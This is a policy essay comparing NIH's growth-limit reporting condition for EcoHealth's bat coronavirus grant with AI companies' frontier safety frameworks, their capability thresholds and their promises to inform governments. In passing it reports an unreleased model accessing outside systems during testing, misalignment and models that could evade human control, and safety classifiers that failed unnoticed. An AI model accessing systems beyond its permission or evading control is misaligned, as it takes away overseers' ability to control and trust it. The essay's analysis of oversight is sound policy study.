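Chemical companies are waiting for the EPA to tell them how much contamination they must find before they report it. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research, set a reporting threshold for one of its grantees, EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH.

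The growth limit was a measured trigger for a dangerous capability, and the researchers took the measurement themselves, much as AI companies test their own models. Five years later, NIH and EcoHealth were arguing about whether a virus had passed the limit, and neither had the laboratory records.

### Where the limit came from

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. (SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers do such experiments partly to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. People often call these experiments gain-of-function research, though scientists also use the term for much safer work.

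EcoHealth's grant had begun a few months earlier. The fullest account of what followed is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. In May 2016 NIAID, the NIH institute in charge of the grant, read EcoHealth's annual report and warned that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that its altered viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if one of them passed a growth limit or grew better in human airway cells. In July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply, and made the growth limit a condition of the grant.

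EcoHealth had therefore proposed its own trigger, and the offer probably helped it keep its funding. US agencies do something similar when they promise mitigation to avoid a full environmental impact statement.

NIAID reworded the condition in 2018. EcoHealth now had to notify the agency immediately if an experiment produced a virus with growth enhanced "by more than one log", or tenfold, "compared to wild-type strains". NIAID also warned that further work with such a virus might need a review by HHS.

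NIH officials explained in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that there was too little data on how harmful or transmissible these new viruses were. They chose growth as a stand-in, to signal that the research needed another look.

### The mouse experiment and the late report

The experiment in dispute used mice that carried a human protein through which some coronaviruses enter cells. Researchers infected some mice with a natural bat coronavirus and others with a version that had a surface protein from a different bat virus. The mice given the altered virus became sicker, which NIH (2021) called an unexpected result in a letter to Congress. Kim (2021), in *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?*, put the altered virus's load at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the original strain, an increase of three to four logs when the limit was one log.

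EcoHealth says it described this experiment in its fourth annual report, which it emailed to NIH on April 25, 2018. It discussed its work with NIH staff on a call that July, and by its account nobody raised a concern.

The fifth report, which contained further results, was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system that July but didn't submit it until August 3, 2021, 11 days after NIH asked for it. EcoHealth said the system had locked it out when NIH renewed the grant. The inspector general's auditors found no evidence of a lockout. An NIH official testified that a forensic audit had found none either, according to a letter from the House's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024).

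Departmental policy also required NIH to ask about a missing report within 30 days, but NIH took almost two years to do so.

On October 20, 2021, NIH told Congress that the grant required EcoHealth to report the growth "right away" and that EcoHealth had failed to do so. NIH gave EcoHealth five days to hand over all its unpublished data. EcoHealth replied on October 26 that it had reported the experiment three and a half years earlier.

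NIH could not tell whether the fourth and fifth reports described the same experiment, so in November it asked for the original notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth didn't have them. In a follow-up letter, NIH (2022) said that the Wuhan laboratory had created and kept the records, and insisted that the grant's terms gave NIH a right to see them. EcoHealth forwarded the request to Wuhan but had received no answer by December 2022. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the laboratory 18 months before asking for the records, and that political tension had since shut down communication with the scientists there.

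The records might have been an independent check, at least on EcoHealth's reports. NIH would have had a much better chance of getting them in 2018, when EcoHealth's staff were still meeting regularly with the Wuhan scientists.

### What counts as growth

EcoHealth's main scientific defense concerned the meaning of "growth". Virologists normally measure growth by titer, the concentration of virus that can still infect cells. The mouse experiment instead counted copies of the virus's genetic material, some of which come from dead or incomplete virus. EcoHealth also said that the difference appeared only early in the experiment, that there were few mice, and that nobody had repeated the work.

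The point about dead virus is correct, but dead virus would have to account for a very large gap. Both viruses leave dead particles, so counting them doesn't by itself favor either one. If the altered virus produced 1,000 times as many copies as the original, the low end of Kim's range, its infectious virus would have stayed within the tenfold limit only if it left at least 100 times as many copies per infectious particle as the original did. That could happen in a small experiment with noisy data, but EcoHealth couldn't show that it had, because by its own account nobody measured titer.

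This defense is awkward for EcoHealth, because if titer was the right measure, nobody had checked whether the virus was under the limit. EcoHealth had also used the term loosely. Its fifth report described the altered virus as showing "an increasing viral titer", a phrase NIH quoted back to it.

EcoHealth's better argument is that the difference disappeared, because the condition didn't specify when to compare the two viruses. NIH could reasonably say that a gap of more than one log on any day was enough, while EcoHealth could reasonably say that only their final levels mattered. NIH could have settled the question in 2016 with one sentence.

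EcoHealth and NIH also disagreed about what "immediately" meant. EcoHealth believed that an annual report satisfied the requirement. The auditors agreed with NIH that it did not, but found that NIH had never clearly defined how or by when a grantee should give notice. The 15-day rule for US drug companies avoids this problem. NIH promised to write a definition within 90 days of the audit's publication.

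The auditors did not judge whether the virus had passed the limit, which they considered a scientific question outside their remit, but they concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research. If the fourth report contained the relevant result, as EcoHealth maintains, NIH had it for more than three years before complaining. EcoHealth took the silence to mean that NIH saw no problem. A regulator that doesn't respond to a possible breach makes the rule harder to enforce later.

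A tighter condition could have named the test, counted a tenfold difference on any day, set a deadline in days and required EcoHealth to hold copies of the raw data. That would have removed most of the argument, though perhaps at the cost of extra tests. (Some quantities are easier to pin down, such as the computing power used to train an AI model, but they may say less about danger.)

Even a perfectly measured growth limit would miss a virus that grew no faster but made the mice sicker. Illness is closer to what people fear, but the condition did not mention it. In *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), sent to a senior NIH official, members of Congress complained that EcoHealth had not specified in its proposal how it would evaluate the viruses' ability to cause disease. EcoHealth had also suggested treating better growth in human airway cells as a warning sign, which might have caught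 some dangers that a comparison in mice would not. The auditors' account of the condition NIAID adopted mentions only the growth limit.

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the organization and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. This was a severe penalty for a nonprofit that depended on government grants, but it came almost seven years after the fourth report, so it did not prompt a timely review of the virus.

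Whether EcoHealth broke the condition does not depend on where COVID-19 came from. NIH said that the viruses studied under the grant were genetically too distant to have become the virus that causes COVID-19. Democrats, the minority on the House Select Subcommittee, also reported that the panel had received no evidence that work under the grant created it. The origin of the pandemic remains in dispute, but NIH needed to hear about unexpected growth in 2018 regardless.

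### Which projects reached federal review

The system that HHS set up in December 2017 to replace the funding pause never reviewed EcoHealth's research. That system covers proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause much serious illness or death. It is "enhanced" if scientists have made it more transmissible or more harmful.

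An agency that wants to fund a project first decides whether it fits this description. If so, the agency refers the proposal to a group of HHS officials with expertise in areas such as biosafety, law and ethics. The group weighs the risks against the benefits, considers whether a safer method would answer the same question, and makes a recommendation. The agency then decides whether to follow it.

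This is a significance trigger that the funding agency applies, as a firm does in other fields. The agency has no profit at stake, but it has already found the science worth considering for funding, and a referral would delay the work and might bring unwelcome conditions. NIH decided that EcoHealth's work did not qualify because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans. That follows the definition, but it is an odd reason to skip a review, since the mouse experiment was meant to test whether proteins from such viruses could attach to a human receptor.

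By September 2022, almost five years after the system began, HHS had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all referred by NIAID. Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and HHS allowed them to continue. The group found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens.

Three is far fewer than the 21 projects that NIH identified in 2014 as containing paused experiments. The comparison doesn't prove that agencies failed to refer projects, because the pause used a different definition and may have discouraged scientists from proposing such work. To find out whether they did, an independent reviewer would have to check a sample of the proposals that agencies did not refer. The HHS group can't do this because it sees only what the agencies send.

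GAO criticized the system mainly for leaving "reasonably anticipated" undefined. One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". A project with a 60 percent chance of producing a dangerous virus would qualify under the first reading but not the second. HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were already clear, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion".

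Staff did not always treat that guidance as a reason to refer a proposal. In spring 2020, while considering another EcoHealth grant, they noticed a possible reference to enhanced pathogens and asked for more information. They concluded that the experiments didn't meet the criteria but that this might change. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, they did not send the proposal to NIAID's own review committee. They added another condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and report if it got certain results. This was more than a year before NIH discovered what had happened under the first condition.

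GAO also could not tell whether the HHS group had the right expertise, because HHS kept the group's membership secret. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted that concern but thought HHS could publish the members' qualifications without their names.

Privately funded research was mostly outside the system. White House officials couldn't tell GAO how much of this work is privately funded. A separate program regulates private laboratories, but only if they handle pathogens on a federal list. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told that program about a plan that could have enhanced the COVID-19 virus. Seven months later, the CDC added to the list viruses made by combining the COVID-19 virus with certain genetic material from the original SARS virus. The new entry did not cover the work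 of Boston University researchers who posted results in October 2022 from combining two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

A list leaves researchers less room for judgment than "reasonably anticipated" does, but officials have to foresee each danger to list it. Here they learned of one only because somebody reported it voluntarily. The government's biosecurity advisers also wanted a broader definition for the HHS review. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported that in early 2023 the advisers recommended including pathogens that are only moderately transmissible, because they worried that requiring a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent could leave out risky research.

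### The funding suspension of 2025

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024 that was due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to strengthen oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research and to issue guidance on suspending federal funding for it in the meantime. NIH suspended its funding for such research that June until a new policy takes effect, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about its reviews.

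A suspension spares officials from weighing a project's benefits against its risks, but they still have to decide which projects it covers. GAO's broad definition includes any research that adds, removes or enhances a microbe's traits in a way that could increase the risk of illness or death in humans. Under it, GAO counted experiments on a self-spreading vaccine meant to eradicate Ebola in African wildlife, even though the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach people.

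A project that meets the definition can now lose its federal funding, whereas under the 2017 system it faced an extra review. Scientists and funding agencies therefore have a stronger reason to argue that a borderline project falls outside the definition. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would give an independent board, rather than the agency that wants to fund a project, the final say over federal funding for high-risk research.

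## What AI companies' safety frameworks promise to tell governments

EcoHealth proposed its own growth limit, which its funder then made a condition of the grant. The leading AI companies have also set their own limits, in their frontier safety frameworks, but they can change them without anyone else's permission. Any promise to tell a government when a company cannot make a model safe enough should be in its framework, because that is where the company explains how it judges the remaining risk.

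### How Google's framework works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first framework in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), centers on capability thresholds that Google calls "critical capability levels". Each one describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. For example, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Other levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. In 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

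Suppose Google wants to release a new model. Its staff first run early-warning tests to measure how close the model is to a critical level. One test might measure how often the model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The staff try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, since its users will probably do the same. They set an alert threshold a little below the critical level, so that they get a warning before a model can reach that level between rounds of testing. Say the threshold on this test is 60 percent, and the model scores 64.

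Google then assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with help from outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model. Google can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, and close suspicious accounts.

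Next the staff assess the residual risk. If the model has reached a critical level, they must add a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Google promises not to release the model until that function has accepted it.

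### Where Google's judgment comes in

Up to this point, the process resembles the one that leads to a consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR. Google makes every decision itself and has a lot of discretion in several of them.

Google can move the alert threshold after a model has reached it. If Google thinks the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, its plan "may include updating the alert threshold". This can be reasonable, because a model might score 64 percent on an easy test without being able to help anyone build a weapon, and an alert that every model triggers is useless, as the FDA's cancer office found with its urgent safety reports. But EcoHealth would have had to ask its funder before raising its tenfold limit once a virus had passed it. Google's wording is also new. In both 2025 versions, Google suggested adding more tests for a model far from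 the critical level.

Google may also take rival models into account. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1 in 1,000 a year without AI, a rival's poorly protected model raises it to 5 in 1,000, and Google's model would raise it to 5.2 in 1,000. Google's model would add little to a risk that is already five times its level without AI. If every developer reasons this way, each can find its own residual risk acceptable and have nothing to report.

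Under its safety framework, Google has to reduce the residual risk from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation only before it releases a model externally, not while its employees use the model or its researchers develop it further. Google believes that background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk of misuse by staff. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers.

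The critical levels have become less specific, too. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set one of its cyberattack levels at a tenfold reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack, and its level for AI research gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. Version 3.1 drops both numbers and refers instead to "sufficient uplift" in cyberattacks and to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Expected harm arguably matters more than the cost of an attack, but an outsider would find it harder to show that Google had misjudged it.

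### Google's clause on informing governments

Under section 5.2 of its framework, Google will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A further condition is that sharing should "facilitate safety of frontier AI". The information "may include" the model's characteristics, the test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. The section doesn't name an authority or set a deadline.

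This is a residual-risk trigger, since it depends on a risk that Google has not mitigated. If the rest of the framework works, the condition should rarely be met, because either the safeguards make the risk acceptable or Google keeps the model in-house and can say that it poses no material risk to the public. The clause would mainly matter after something had gone wrong, for instance if thieves had copied the weights or users had found a way around the safeguards.

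A government would probably want to hear earlier than that. If Google held back a model because it could not stop the model from helping with weapons, other developers might be only months away from building a similar one. Google could keep its promise as written without telling anyone about the model.

Google's clause has barely changed since February 2025, when the company aimed to share information where it would help "the development of safe AI". Google still uses the verb "aim", but now refers to the "safety of frontier AI", which is slightly broader.

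### The other companies' rules

The table compares Google's rules with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI also has an older document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation of the company's approach and the *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how its practices fit the law.

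| Company | Who decides | If safeguards fall short | What it promises to tell a government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | an unnamed "governance function" | no external release | will "aim to share" information about an unmitigated risk |
| Anthropic | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | will delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "would strongly consider pausing" | nothing specific when a model reaches a threshold; publishes risk reports |
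| OpenAI | its leadership, advised by an internal safety group | no deployment | will report incidents that it determines are reportable |
| Meta | the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | no deployment; development only if risks are "within acceptable levels" | will send summaries of internal-use risks "as appropriate" |

At all four companies, insiders make the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. At Meta, a director and the Chief AI Officer rate a model's risk before safeguards and also decide whether to release it. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who would probably prevail if they disagreed.

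Anthropic has built in more outside scrutiny. If it wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are just as dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's. This partly addresses the problem in the biological attack example, because the company would at least have to publish the 5 in 1,000 as well as the 0.2.

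For its most capable models, Anthropic must also obtain a public review from outside experts if it has removed so much from a published risk report that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they see almost all of the unredacted report. This comes close to an independent check, although Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and decides whether a model is capable enough to need a review.

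Meta is the most specific about measurement. If a model solves at least 75 percent of the problems in any category of a simple set of hacking exercises, given ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk and will not deploy it until Meta has run harder tests. Someone with access to the model and the exercises could repeat that measurement. As an example of what it would accept from a model with dangerous biological abilities, Meta says the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on one set of hazardous questions, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical range of attacks on its safeguards. Readers can debate whether 40 percent is enough, whereas a phrase like "acceptable level" gives them no specific threshold to debate.

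OpenAI defines tiers of capability but decides whether a model has reached one by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This default resembles the GDPR's rule for data breaches, but it leads OpenAI to strengthen safeguards, not necessarily to tell anyone outside the company.

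### What they would tell a government

OpenAI's framework ties reports to incidents. After an incident, staff determine whether any law requires a report or whether other outreach is "advisable", and they will send the authorities what they have gathered within the legal deadline. If OpenAI judged a model too dangerous to deploy but no incident had occurred, the framework would keep the model off the market without requiring OpenAI to notify anyone.

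Anthropic relies on publication. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. Because Anthropic says it "will" do this and gives a number of days, an outsider could in principle catch it missing the deadline. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, just as a drug company's deadline in Europe starts when the company identifies an emerging safety issue.

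Because anyone can read a published notice, it is less likely than a private letter to sit in a backlog, as more than 3,000 chemical notices did at the EPA. But Anthropic may remove details that would endanger the public or reveal trade secrets, so it would leave out a weakness that lets people extract instructions for a weapon, even though a government would need to know about it. For the most dangerous biological and chemical threats, Anthropic plans to identify the likeliest routes to an attack and share recommendations with policymakers. These recommendations concern threats in general, and the plan doesn't oblige the company to say that a particular model's safeguards have failed.

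Meta has the most regular arrangement on paper. It will assess the risk of catastrophe from its own internal use of models and, "as appropriate", give "relevant authorities" a summary. It also says it "will" provide expedited updates if it finds an "unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities" in the areas its framework covers. This significance trigger is firmly worded, and it is welcome because outsiders would struggle to see rapid progress inside a company. But Meta still decides what counts as unprecedented, and it does not say how quickly it would provide the updates.

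Meta's framework also includes a condition very close to the one a residual-risk trigger would need. A model can be "critical" if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot mitigate that risk under its planned deployment. Meta then has to tighten access to the weights and may not deploy the model until safeguards reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the deployment plan. Meta does not have to tell a government that it has reached this conclusion.

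### Promises since Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including these four, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their promise to inform governments was vaguer. They would give trusted parties, including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish, as appropriate. The commitments were voluntary and set no deadline for sharing this information.

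Anthropic went further in October 2024, when its revised policy promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the ASL-2 standard, its baseline safeguards at the time. This trigger was better designed than Google's in one respect, because it depended on what the model could do. Anthropic would have had to send the notice even if it had the stronger safeguards ready, so sending it would not have meant admitting failure. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no such clause.

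The promises to stop have weakened as well. In February 2025, Google wrote that its response to a risk for which it lacked adequate safeguards "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, doesn't mention a hold in its passage on response plans, and neither does version 3.1. The earlier wording was a weak commitment, and Google still promises not to release a model whose residual risk it finds unacceptable, but it no longer suggests that it might stop developing one.

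Meta's change is the clearest because the company lists it in its change log. Between 2025 and 2026, the required measure went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. Meta also widened the main test for both levels, so a model now generally has to "substantially contribute to" a threat rather than "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore reach the high level, but the consequences of reaching it are milder.

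OpenAI used to say it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second matters more, because it lets the least careful company affect what the others consider releasing.

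Anthropic made the most far-reaching change. From the first version in September 2023, its policy was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. But under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic must match them. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor, when a promise to delay would probably be needed most.

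These changes have not stopped companies from pausing. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during testing. It was also preparing a new Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive announced the pause in a public essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and wrote there that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing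 (or required)" to hold it back. Developers have mostly been willing so far, but a government can't rely on that, because companies can end a voluntary pause when they choose.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic presents its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google likewise thinks some safeguards do little for society unless every leading developer adopts them.

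I find this argument fairly persuasive about pausing, but much less so about telling a government. A confidential notice doesn't slow training, and rivals need never see it. It might even help with the problem Anthropic describes, since an official who knows that one company can't make a certain kind of model safe can ask the others how they are managing. None of these frameworks explains why competition would rule out such a notice.

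Companies may also worry that a government would restrict only the developer that came forward, just as Australia's environmental regulator could issue on-the-spot fines only to people who had already obtained an approval. They may also fear that the notice would leak, or turn up in a lawsuit after an accident. These risks are real, and much the same ones seem to keep organizations from consulting data protection regulators.

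The second reason is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one area could not show the safety margin it had promised, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has since redefined its threshold for automated research twice, and says the concept "has proven difficult to operationalize".

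The difficulty is real and justifies some of the rewriting. EcoHealth's dispute with NIH showed what can happen when a limit stays fixed while people disagree about how to measure it. But uncertainty is a poor reason to leave out a duty to report. The EPA asks chemical companies to send in worrying studies before reaching a conclusion, because waiting for certainty means reporting too late. A framework could likewise require a company to notify the government whenever it can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

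### Whether any of them is a residual-risk trigger

None of the four frameworks contains a true residual-risk trigger. Google sets the right condition but only aims to act on it. Meta sets a similar condition but does not promise notice when it is met, and its promise of expedited updates depends on how fast capabilities grow. OpenAI reports after incidents. Anthropic will report to everyone at the same time, on a schedule, with sensitive parts removed.

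The missing clause would not be hard to write, because the companies already produce the necessary records. At Google, a governance body must accept or reject the residual risk before a release. OpenAI documents why it considers a risk acceptable and under what conditions that might change. A company could promise to notify a named agency within, say, three days of rejecting a model's residual risk, and to include the test results and the safety case. An inspector could then compare the date of the decision with the date of the notice, as inspectors do with drug reports. The company would still decide whether the risk was acceptable, so it could avoid having to notify the agency by accepting the risk.

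Without such a clause, making the frameworks binding does little to ensure that companies inform governments. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a company that has promised only to "aim to share" information can tell the government nothing and still argue that it kept its promise.

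## How AI companies have judged their own thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. After testing Opus 4, the company could no longer rule out that it could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, though it hadn't established this. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as a "high" capability model, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm.

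Outsiders had some means of checking Anthropic's decision, because the US and British governments' AI testing institutes had examined Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic's 2024 promise to notify a US government body should also have applied, but a separate notice would have given officials little new information because the company announced the decision publicly.

These early decisions concerned misuse by people. As late as October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) said that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly because of such misuse. In 2026 the companies had to judge two things that are harder to test: how much AI was speeding up AI research, and misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

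A company can be cautious about what its models can do and still have safeguards that fail. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was acting as though its models could significantly help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to an article on Webull. But its risk report that month also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those eleven months, a government that knew only that the classifiers existed would have overestimated how much protection they gave.

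### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, because models could then improve faster than people can build safeguards for them. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speed-up, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

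In February 2026, Anthropic first tried to show that such risks were very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

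The next report came out on August 14. Anthropic concluded that the pace had not yet doubled but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its best tests for automated research were no longer useful because the models scored too high on them.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

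The public sentence may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess. But in 2025 the company had strengthened its biological safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a threshold had been reached. By that standard, the private estimate would have been enough to treat the research threshold as crossed in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The review still considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then, and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

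METR based this on much better access than outsiders usually get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

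Much of the public case depends on an index that combines many benchmark scores. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. The table compares METR's estimates with Anthropic's, using figures from Brinsa and Bot Mutiny.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's August report, public version | less than 2 |
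| The same report, private version | just under 2, plausibly more |
| METR, from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR, from Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

These figures can't settle whether the pace has doubled. The confidence interval for the index runs from well below the threshold to well above it, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The threshold's second part leaves room for argument too. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If overall progress is exactly twice as fast, AI's own contribution would then bring it to only about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That falls short if AI alone has to double the pace,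 but Anthropic's wording, as Cotra reports it, only requires that AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks the company had already crossed the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version.)

People outside Anthropic could hardly have made this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear when the unreleased models are added. Even METR's readers have to take much on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI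 developers". That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from competitors but not from a government, and Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena it.

Anthropic then changed its position within days. In early November it wrote in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on an observed speed-up from current ones. METR had published between the two filings, though Anthropic may already have been planning the change.

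The threshold therefore triggered almost four months after the July models that METR thought might have crossed it. US drug companies get 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect, although they don't first have to estimate a rate of progress. A securities regulator is also a strange recipient for Anthropic's filing, because it checks whether investors have been told enough and has no particular expertise in what to do about self-improving AI. The maker of Acthar was franker with the drug regulator than in its financial filings, whereas Anthropic made its clearest known statement to a US agency about this threshold in a financial filing.

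The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in November was a further step, and its policy did not clearly require one.

Google has reached the opposite conclusion about its own work. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as not reached. Google's research may have sped up less, or Google may have applied a looser test, but readers can't tell which from the listing alone.

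### Why the risk from misalignment was low

In the same August report, Anthropic chose the more cautious of two defensible ratings when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but that it had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

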